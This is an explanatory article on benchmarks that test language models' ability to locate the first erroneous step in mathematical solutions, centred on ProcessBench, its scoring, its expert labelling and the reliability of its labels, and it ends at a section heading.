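# Reasoning models detecting the first erroneous step in mathematical solutions

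## What the task is and how it is scored

The task tests how well language models can check mathematical solutions. A model receives a problem and a solution divided into steps, and must name the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. The solution usually comes from another language model. Language models often make mistakes partway through a solution and sometimes still reach the right answer, so checking only the final answer misses some bad reasoning.

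Developers care about the task because they want to train models on the quality of their reasoning as well as on their answers, which requires a way to tell good steps from bad ones. It also matters to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Until late 2024, the usual tool was the process reward model (PRM), which learns from labelled examples to score each step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then introduced *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions. They found that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model they had only prompted to look for errors, beat every PRM they tried. The importance of that result depends largely on what the test requires and how it is scored.

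### The task

Write P for the problem and s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ for the n steps of the solution. The verifier, meaning whatever model does the checking, outputs a whole number i between −1 and n − 1. If i is 0 or more, the verifier places the earliest error in step sᵢ. If i is −1, it holds every step to be right. A step is simply a paragraph, and because the count starts from 0, step 2 is the third paragraph. (Some other benchmarks count from 1.)

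Zheng and colleagues gave their human annotators four typical kinds of error: a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, and a missing condition or justification. A step that leaves out a needed argument is therefore wrong even if everything it states is true. The annotators used their own expertise to judge other cases.

The task asks only for the first error, rather than a mark for every step, because steps after an error can be hard to label. Suppose a step finds x = 2 where the true value is 3, and the next step doubles it to get 4. The doubling is valid but the result is false, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the second step is correct. The first error avoids this difficulty because everything it builds on is correct. The grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), written for Claude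 Opus 5.5, still specifies that valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error, and neither is a valid method that differs from the reference solution.

Only the first erroneous step counts in scoring. A solution may contain a later, unrelated error, but a verifier that finds only that one gets no credit.

### A worked example

One of the ProcessBench problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote this solution, here in paraphrase:

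- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360k) for any whole number k.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: Hence n = 28.

The correct label is 2. The true identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the solution dropped the minus sign. Numerically, cos 208° is about −0.883 and cos 28° is about +0.883. The error is easy to miss because the solution introduces the formula with a true statement, that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°. But reflection about 180° sends θ to 360° − θ. Using that would have given the correct answer, 360 − 208 = 152, since cos 152° is also about −0.883.

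Steps 3 and 4 show why it is hard to label the steps after an error. Step 3 applies a correct identity correctly, and step 4 reads off the result. Neither step contains a new mistake, but together they lead to a wrong answer.

### Two kinds of verifier

The simplest way to train a model on mathematics is to reward it when its final answer matches the known one. An outcome reward model (ORM) can be used when the correct answer isn't available. It learns to give a whole solution one score, usually a prediction of whether the final answer is right. Process supervision instead trains or selects models by the correctness of their steps, using a process reward model (PRM) to score each step.

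The first large set of step labels came from people. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains some 800,000 human judgments on the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Labellers gave a step +1 if it was right and useful, 0 if it was not wrong but made no progress, and −1 if it was wrong. In one of these solutions, a model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller gave 0 to the first step, which restates the aim, 0 to the second, which proposes to factor both numbers, and −1 to the third, which factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴. That product is actually 320,000, and the solution ends by giving 320,000 as a factor of 200,000. Later in the project the labellers stopped at the first mistake, so much of the training data already followed the convention that ProcessBench uses. Human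 labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) lists the substitutes that followed, among them labels that a program infers by sampling continuations of a step and counting how many reach the right answer.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, distinguish discriminative PRMs, which output a score straight away, from generative ones, which first write a critique of the step and then score it. The discriminative design is the older, and its score for step t is

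rₜ = σ( f(P, s₀, …, sₜ) )

where f is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that yields a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In training, each step carries a label y, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the model pays a penalty of −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). A right step that it scores at 0.9 costs it 0.11; the same step at 0.1 costs 2.30. Note what goes into f: the problem and the steps up to t, but nothing later.

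A PRM's scores are converted to an index with a threshold, and the answer is the first step that scores below it. Suppose a PRM gives steps 0 to 4 of the cosine solution the invented scores 0.97, 0.95, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is step 2, even though step 4 has the lowest score. With a threshold of 0.3 the answer is step 4, and with 0.1 the solution passes. A higher threshold therefore makes the verifier stricter. For the PRMs that output such scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, the grade-school part of their benchmark, and kept it for the harder parts. This lowered the PRMs' scores only a little. When the team chose the best threshold for each part separately, Skywork-PRM-7B's score on the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1.

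A critic is a general language model that is given a prompt and no further training. Zheng and colleagues gave the model the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and asked it to review each paragraph and finish with the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there was none. The critic therefore sees the whole solution at once, including the final answer, and can reason in writing before giving its verdict. Given the cosine solution, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, flagged the identity in step 2 as possibly wrong, tested it at θ = 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and answered 2. A discriminative PRM gives its verdict without written reasoning. A generative PRM is also trained on step labels, but it reasons in writing first, much as a critic does.

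QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini are reasoning models, meaning their developers trained them to write a long chain of thought, trying and revising approaches, before they answer. Any language model can serve as a critic, and most of the critics in ProcessBench were not reasoning models.

### The score

A test set contains flawed solutions and error-free ones, and ProcessBench treats the two groups separately. Error accuracy, E, is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step. Correct accuracy, C, is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts by answering −1. The headline figure is their harmonic mean, the balanced F1:

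F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level part of the benchmark, o1-mini had an error accuracy of 74.8 and a correct accuracy of 91.7. That gives 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / 166.5, or 82.4. An ordinary average would have given 83.3, hardly a difference. The choice of mean starts to matter when a verifier is lopsided, as some of the critics on Omni-MATH were:

| Verifier | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Ordinary average | Balanced F1 |
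|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (hypothetical) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.9 | 98.3 | 49.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 82.4 |

A verifier that always answers −1 accepts every error-free solution but finds no errors, so its accuracies are 100 and 0. Their harmonic mean is 0, whereas their ordinary average is 50. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower accuracy, so Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with 0.9 on the flawed solutions, could not have scored above 1.8 regardless of how many error-free solutions it accepted. This tendency to pass flawed work as correct is called over-acceptance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It reported an error in nearly every solution, sometimes at the right step, and this lowers the score just as much under the formula.

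Error accuracy depends partly on luck, since a verifier that picks a step at random will sometimes choose the right one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on 200 flawed GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, guessing from position alone could score at most 19.3%, while two modest prompted models scored 52.0% and 48.5%. An error accuracy of 20% on short solutions therefore shows almost no skill.

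In most of machine learning, F1 means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that are reported). *VeryTrace* (2026) uses this ordinary F1 when it reports 0.899 for error detection on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, so that figure is not comparable with o1-mini's 93.2 on the same problems, which is a balanced F1. The two measures can differ greatly. Of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, 759 are flawed. A verifier that marked all 1,000 as flawed would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.759 and an ordinary F1 of 0.86, but its balanced F1 would be 0 because it would misjudge every correct solution.

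### Judging and locating

A verifier that solves the cosine problem itself gets 152, sees that the solution ends with 28, and can conclude that something is wrong without having found the error in step 2. Error accuracy requires both judging the solution correctly and locating its error. A verifier scores zero on a flawed solution whether it accepts the solution or rejects it but blames the wrong paragraph. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the first failure false acceptance and the second inaccurate step identification. The remaining failure is false rejection, in which the verifier rejects a sound solution. Separating the first two matters in practice because a stricter prompt or threshold may fix false acceptance without helping a verifier that looks for the error in the wrong place.

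A model can recognize that a proof is invalid without finding the erroneous step. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models check 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory. Binary accuracy measures whether the model told valid proofs from invalid ones; exact accuracy also requires it to identify the erroneous step in invalid proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 88.29% on the binary measure and 72.29% on the exact one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.14% and 48.00%. Valid proofs count the same way in both measures, so the gap consists entirely of invalid proofs that the model rejected for the wrong step: 56 of the 350 for GPT-5.4 and 81 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such mistakes are tolerable when the goal is only to filter out invalid proofs, but they are a serious defect for process supervision because the training signal would penalize the wrong step.

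*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests error location by itself. Its prompt tells the model that its final answer is wrong and asks only for the step where the reasoning first went wrong, not the step where the failure becomes visible.

It is less settled whether getting better at solving problems makes a model better at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' solutions and found that they located errors markedly better when they also received a corrected version of the student's own work. The paper takes this to suggest that general problem-solving ability has little bearing on locating errors. Zhou and colleagues cite three studies in which the two abilities rise together. These views could both be right, because a strong solver can compare a solution with its own answer, which helps it judge whether the solution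 is correct but does not show which step is wrong.

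## Tests of error finding before reasoning models

By 2023, leading language models could solve more than 80% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and several research groups began testing whether they could also find mistakes in a given solution. The models were much worse at finding mistakes than at solving problems. GPT-4, the best model in the first of these tests, was right about half the time, and smaller models trained to find mistakes sometimes did better.

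### How the tests were built

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, built a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake from puzzles in which a mistake is hard to dispute. Google's PaLM 2 worked through five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects as they change hands, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. In one attempt to sort four words, the fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite". The correct label is step 4, even though step 5 restores the word and gives the right answer. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

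The benchmark *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023) applied the idea to mathematics. It took some problems from GSM8K unchanged and reversed others. One original problem asks how much change a buyer gets from $4,000 after buying five phones at $700 each. The reversed version gives the change, $500, and asks how much the buyer handed over. A smaller group of problems asks for a short program. The tested model judges whether a solution is right and, if it is wrong, identifies the first wrong step and explains the error. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this format to seven subjects, taking its mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

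In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on solutions that all reach the right final answer, so verifiers could not use the answer to tell which solutions were flawed. Their MR-MATH set has 83 flawed solutions and 76 sound ones.

| Test | Source problems | Who wrote the solutions | Who labelled them | Solutions | What the model must give |
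|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Five symbolic tasks from BIG-Bench | PaLM 2 | Non-experts, and a program for brackets | 2,186 | First wrong step, or none |
| MR-GSM8K | GSM8K, partly rewritten | MetaMath-7B | Trained annotators | 2,999 | Verdict, first wrong step, reason |
| MR-Ben | MMLU, plus logic and coding sets | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2, Mistral-Medium | Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree | 5,975, of which 918 in mathematics | Verdict, first wrong step, reason |
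| MR-MATH | MATH | Abel and WizardMath | Undergraduates strong in mathematics | 159 | Verdict, first wrong step |

*Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (2024) introduced MathCheck-GSM, which uses an automatic tool to turn each GSM8K problem into several tasks and variants. The premise is that a model that really understands a problem should be able to handle all of them. One task is to check a given solution, in which any errors are synthetic.

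### How far error finding lagged behind solving

On BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4 gave the right label for 52.87% of the solutions when Tyen and colleagues asked it about one step at a time, and for 39.80% when it read the whole solution and answered with a single number. PaLM 2's accuracy when checking its own work never exceeded 25%. Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing about each step raised its accuracy from 65.33% to 90.67% on tracking objects but lowered it from 67.67% to 10.33% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each additional call gives the model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. Consistent with this, accuracy on error-free solutions fell as the prompts became more elaborate, though the drop has little effect on the overall percentage because 1,708 of the 2,186 solutions contain an error.

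MR-GSM8K uses a composite called the MR-Score, whose published values correspond to these weights:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × A(step) + 0.5 × A(reason)

A(step) is error accuracy. A(reason) is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step and also explains the error correctly. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures the verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

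Here TP counts the sound solutions that the model accepts, TN the flawed ones it rejects, FP the flawed ones it accepts and FN the sound ones it rejects. A model that makes no mistakes has an MCC of 1, and one that accepts every solution has an MCC of 0. GPT-4-Turbo had an MCC of 63.3 (on a scale of 100), a step accuracy of 48.8 and a reason accuracy of 46.3, so its MR-Score was 12.7 + 14.6 + 23.2, or 50.5.

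The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. The last column converts them to ProcessBench's balanced F1, using the share of sound solutions accepted as the accuracy on correct solutions.

| Model | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Right step | Right step and reason | MR-Score | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 | 93.8 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 21.3 |
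| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 | 89.8 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 95.6 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 78.4 |
| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 77.4 |

GPT-4-Turbo rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in 43% of them it identified the wrong step. When it found the right step, it could usually explain the error. The explanation figures are somewhat inflated because GPT-4-Turbo also graded the explanations, and it accepted 218 of the 626 that human experts had marked wrong. The effect on overall scores was small, since GPT-4's MR-Score was 49.5 with human grading and 51.2 with automatic grading.

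Claude 3 Sonnet came close to GPT-4 at solving GSM8K problems but finished 27 points behind GPT-4-Turbo at checking them. MR-Ben shows a similar pattern. Mistral-Large scored 81.2% on MMLU and GPT-4-Turbo scored 86.4%, but their MR-Scores were 21.3 and 43.2. Comparing MMLU scores with MR-Scores somewhat exaggerates the gap between solving and checking, because guessing earns a quarter of the marks on a four-option exam and almost nothing on the MR-Score, half of which depends on a correct explanation. Accuracy at locating the error needs no such adjustment, and GPT-4-Turbo located the error in only 46.5% of the flawed solutions in the mathematics part of MR-Ben.

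Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of error finding. MetaMath-70B, a model tuned on GSM8K-style problems, got an MR-Score of 0.0 because it did not follow the grading instructions and answered in the format it was trained on.

Other models did grade the solutions, but a few examples in the prompt could change their verdicts. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues added three graded examples, two of them showing sound solutions, the share of sound solutions that Claude 3 Haiku accepted rose from 70.4% to 99.0%, and the share of flawed ones it rejected fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. The same examples hardly affected o1-mini.

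Another experiment in MR-Ben separates failing to notice an error from failing to locate it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues took 100 flawed solutions per subject and told the models in advance that each one was wrong. Llama-3-70B's accuracy at finding the erroneous step more than doubled, from 14.5% to 34.6%, which means much of its difficulty had been noticing that a solution was wrong. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 41.6%, which suggests that its main difficulty was locating the error.

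The evidence on GPT-4's bias is mixed, however. Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 21 of its failures on MR-Ben, and in all of them it had accepted a flawed solution. On MR-GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo mostly made the opposite error, rejecting 30.5% of the sound solutions and accepting only 8.2% of the flawed ones. The MR-GSM8K figures deserve more weight, at least for grade-school problems, because the MR-Ben analysis covered only 21 cases.

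Later models have done better on all three tests. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, lead the table above by nearly 20 points. On MR-Ben, o1-mini scored 68.5 in mathematics against GPT-4-Turbo's 44.3, but only 30.7 in logic against GPT-4-Turbo's 34.1. Conventional models have improved too. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) gives the open model Qwen2.5-32B an MR-Score of 55.6 on MR-GSM8K, above GPT-4-Turbo's. On the MR-Ben website, Zeng, Liu and colleagues list Llama-3.1-70B at 30.9, up from 19.2 for its predecessor. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested several reasoning models on BIG-Bench Mistake and concluded that, across all five tasks, they can identify errors of the kind that conventional models miss.

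### Correcting an error once its place is known

A model that can't find its mistakes may still be able to repair them. Tyen and colleagues tested this by using human labels to locate the first error in each solution. PaLM 2 kept the steps before the error and rewrote the faulty step with some randomness, making up to eight attempts to produce a different step. It then continued from the new step to a final answer. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

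| Task | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Tracking objects | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Logical deduction | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
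| Nested brackets | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

Knowing the location clearly helped. But most of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so the claim in the paper's title that models can correct errors is rather strong. The prompt also didn't tell PaLM 2 that it had made a mistake. The model just got another try at the right place, so the experiment measures how useful the location is more than how well a model responds to criticism.

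The method's benefit also depends on the model's initial accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on tracking objects it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%, because at 99% most of the answers it could change are already right. They also simulated imperfect error finders and found that for most tasks the gains exceeded the losses once the finder was right about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4's error-finding accuracy was below that range, at 52.87%.

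### Trained verifiers were ahead

Because prompting worked poorly, Tyen and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of PaLM 2 on four of their five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, for example by 33.57% to 10.98% on brackets. But this comparison favors the small model, because the large one was given whole solutions, which was often its weakest setting. Compared with the large model's best prompt for each task, the small model did better on three tasks and worse on two, with a large gap on logical deduction (6.00% to 38.00%).

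Xia and colleagues have stronger evidence, and it comes from mathematics. They trained a family of process reward models called ReasonEval on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, and compared them with GPT-4 prompted as a critic. They report macro F1, which averages the F1 for right steps and the F1 for wrong ones, so their figures are not comparable with balanced F1. At judging steps, the largest ReasonEval model scored 77.5 on MR-MATH and GPT-4 scored 61.0. MR-MATH comes from the same pool of problems as PRM800K, which may have helped ReasonEval. On MR-GSM8K, for which ReasonEval had no labelled solutions in its training data, it led GPT-4 by 73.5 to 69.0 on the original problems and by 69.3 to 52.2 on the reversed ones. At judging whole solutions, GPT-4 scored about the same as ReasonEval, with 81.7 against 81.0 on the original problems.

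So in early 2024 it was reasonable to expect that a verifier trained on good step labels would locate errors better than a prompted general model. None of these tests compared such a verifier with o1, because MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben included no process reward models and Xia and colleagues did not test o1.

### What the tests could not show

Most of the problems were easy. GSM8K is grade-school arithmetic, MMLU is multiple choice, and Tyen and colleagues call their own tasks artificial. MR-MATH has competition problems, but it includes only 83 flawed solutions, so each one changes error accuracy by 1.2 points. A high score on any of the four is weak evidence that a model can check an argument it would struggle to produce.

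The solutions also came from very few models. MetaMath-7B generated every solution in MR-GSM8K, and both Zeng, Chen and colleagues and Zeng, Liu and colleagues warn that other models, and people, may make different kinds of mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter model tends to make mistakes that a stronger model can catch by redoing the arithmetic. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, and their remaining errors may be harder to detect.

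Synthetic errors, like those in MathCheck-GSM, would make a test easy to enlarge, but they may differ from the errors models make naturally. For a training experiment, Zeng, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into correct GSM8K solutions. More than 90% of a sample passed an expert check. In one that failed, GPT-4 had rewritten 8/3 as 2 and 2/3 and called that a mistake. The researchers then trained Llama-2-70B on about 5,000 of the flawed solutions and 4,000 sound ones. On the natural errors in MR-GSM8K, the trained model found the right step in 20.8% of cases and gave the right reason in 6.3%, and it rejected most of the sound solutions. One experiment can't settle how closely synthetic errors resemble natural ones, but it was a reason to collect natural errors from many models on harder problems, as ProcessBench did at the end of 2024.

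## How ProcessBench was built

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, collected solutions written by language models and recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first erroneous step in each. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree on a label, and the remaining 3,400 became ProcessBench.

### Problems and solutions

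The problems in ProcessBench come from the test sets of four public datasets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The benchmark has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other three datasets.

Eight Qwen models and four Llama models, all released in 2024, generated the solutions. They range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. The team left the four least accurate models out of the two olympiad parts, and a bug kept Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B out of the MATH part. Qwen models generated a little over two-thirds of the solutions in the final set.

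Some models start a new paragraph every line or two, while others put several deductions in one. ProcessBench counts each paragraph as a step, so the team removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide each solution again, with one complete step per paragraph. The reformatting changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Smaller changes did little harm because the experts labelled the reformatted text.

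The same Qwen model compared the final answers with the reference answers. The team then selected 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for every other part. They also tried to avoid drawing too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models, but this worked only partly on GSM8K, where Qwen2-1.5B wrote 37 flawed solutions and 4 sound ones, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote 2 flawed and 21 sound. A verifier could in principle do a little better on GSM8K by recognizing a weak model's style.

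### How the experts labelled the solutions

The experts first had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but they told the team that they hesitated over a step when they were unsure how to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the reference solutions and answers, and told them to keep checking every step. The critics tested on the benchmark don't receive the reference solutions or answers.

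Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, stopping once three had given the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error that the experts could find. Every ProcessBench solution with a wrong final answer therefore has a labelled error.

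| Part | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed a fourth | Flawed: needed a fifth | Sound: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Agreement was lower on harder problems and much lower on flawed solutions. The second difference arises partly because experts who accept a solution all give the same label, −1, while experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still choose different steps as the first error. The flawed olympiad solutions have almost nine steps on average.

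These percentages cover only the solutions that the team kept. Across the four parts, the first three experts agreed on 66% of these solutions. Including the discarded solutions lowers the figure to about 46%, so three experts who had the reference solution gave the same label less than half the time.

Physics experts had similar trouble in a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), in which they looked for the first false step in 18 model-written reasoning traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting adjacent steps as agreement raised the second figure to 64%.

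### Right answers with wrong steps

Half of the solutions in each part reach the right final answer, and many of these still contain an error.

| Part | Solutions with right answers | Of these, flawed | Share flawed | Share of all flawed solutions that have right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 24.4% |
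| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 34.1% |

When these models answered a grade-school problem correctly, their reasoning was almost always sound, but on Omni-MATH more than half of their correct answers came from flawed solutions. A model can reach a correct answer this way by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by spotting a pattern in a few small cases and asserting that it holds in general. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every model, and that no model was notably worse than the rest.

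The harder problems have longer solutions, but the extra length explains little of the increase in flawed solutions. If each step were as likely to contain an error as in the GSM8K solutions that reach the right answer, about 5 or 6% of eight-step solutions would be flawed, far below the 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The experts counted a missing justification as an error and did not record the type of each error, so the 51.8% includes both false statements and gaps in the argument. Discarding solutions probably lowered the figure, since the experts disagreed more about flawed solutions than sound ones. Wrong reference answers would have raised it, because a solution that matches a wrong answer counts as right until the experts find its error.

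Training models on final answers alone would reward 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions along with 241 sound ones, reinforcing bad steps as well as good ones. But it would rarely withhold a reward from sound reasoning, because a solution with a wrong answer nearly always contains a real error.

Zheng and colleagues call this an underlying limitation of training on final answers. Such training still works, and Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, credit it with significant progress on complex reasoning, although they also want to correct the limitation. They examined a widely used training set of solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, that had passed a check of their final answers only. Their trained verifier flagged 53,700 of 674,000 mathematical entries. Human experts reviewed 50 of the flagged entries and agreed that 44 were flawed, which implies that at least 7.0% of the set is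 flawed. In 19 of the 44, the solution had altered the problem or added a false condition.

The true rate is probably higher than 7.0%, since the verifier must have missed some errors. The 7.0% is not directly comparable with the 51.8%, and the difference does not show that reasoning models make far fewer hidden mistakes, because the problems were different and Wu and colleagues checked the summaries that the model wrote after its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

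### How reliable the labels are

Each ProcessBench label is a majority vote among experts, and on hard problems the majority is often narrow. For about a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, two of the five experts disagreed with the final label. The agreement figures imply that, on average, 83% of the experts who saw a flawed Omni-MATH solution chose its final label, compared with 90% on GSM8K. For error-free Omni-MATH solutions the figure is 94%, so a typical expert would have a balanced F1 of about 88. That estimate is generous because the experts' own votes decided the labels. A verifier that disagrees with a tenth of the labels may therefore be making mistakes or may be as accurate as the experts.

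Many of the disagreements between models and labels are small. Wu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, taking a majority vote over eight attempts. It gave the exact label for 84.7% of ProcessBench solutions, came within one step for 90.4%, and correctly judged whether the solution was flawed or sound for 96.2%. So about half of its errors in location were off by a single step. Some of these could be borderline cases, in which one paragraph introduces a doubtful claim and the next relies on it, but the scores alone are not enough to tell them from plain mistakes by the model.

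Discarding the disputed solutions made the remaining labels more trustworthy and the benchmark easier. Every error left in the benchmark was clear enough for three of at most five experts to place it in the same paragraph. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may have been for particularly hard problems. They don't report the discard rate for each part of the benchmark, but it was probably highest for the olympiad problems, where the experts agreed least. If so, ProcessBench understates how much harder it is to find errors in olympiad solutions than in grade-school ones.

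The source datasets themselves contain errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled part of GSM8K and found errors in about 5% of it. For *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), Ballon, Algaba and colleagues had a mathematician read all 4,428 Omni-MATH problems twice. They edited 647 problems, many only to fix formatting, and marked 247 as unsuitable for comparison with a reference answer, including one about the perimeter of "the figure shown" that has no figure.

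Wrong reference answers are a more serious problem because ProcessBench's experts worked with them. Ballon and colleagues took 100 cases in which two automatic graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5 and found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. The rate in Omni-MATH as a whole is likely to be much lower, since wrong reference answers tend to cause such disagreements. One of the problems asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. An expert who trusted the reference might accept a solution that found only the four listed pairs. Taking three votes protects against one expert's carelessness, but not against an error in the reference answer that all three use.

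These audits cover the source problems, not ProcessBench's labels. ProcessBench uses at most 1,000 of the Omni-MATH problems, so the audits do not give its error rate. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate, especially on the olympiad problems.

### Older models and public problems

ProcessBench's solutions have become outdated faster than its labels. Wu and colleagues argue that newer reasoning models make subtler errors. They found that most reasoning models scored above 90 on ProcessBench, by their version of F1, when they only had to judge whether a solution contained an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark, describes the models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions as weak to medium in strength. It also classes only 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, compared with 78.5% of its own material, so ProcessBench contains little work, such as full proofs, that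 has no short answer to check.

Newer solutions are also longer. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the solutions in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Solutions averaged 264 tokens in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, about 757 in its two olympiad parts, and 2,008 in *Hard2Verify*. The longest ProcessBench solution, at 2,142 tokens, is only slightly longer than the average *Hard2Verify* solution. In a longer solution, the verifier has to check more places for an error and keep track of more earlier results.

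Wang and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their experiments, citing the length of its solutions and the risk of contamination. The problems have been public for years, so a verifier may have been trained on them and their reference solutions, and could then do well partly from memory.

Having memorized only the final answer would probably not help a strong verifier much. When Wu and colleagues supplied the reference answers, gpt-oss-120b's exact accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 84.7% without them. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, gained only 2.4 points. Having memorized a full reference solution could help more, because the verifier could compare its steps with the ones being checked.

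## Reasoning models compared with process reward models

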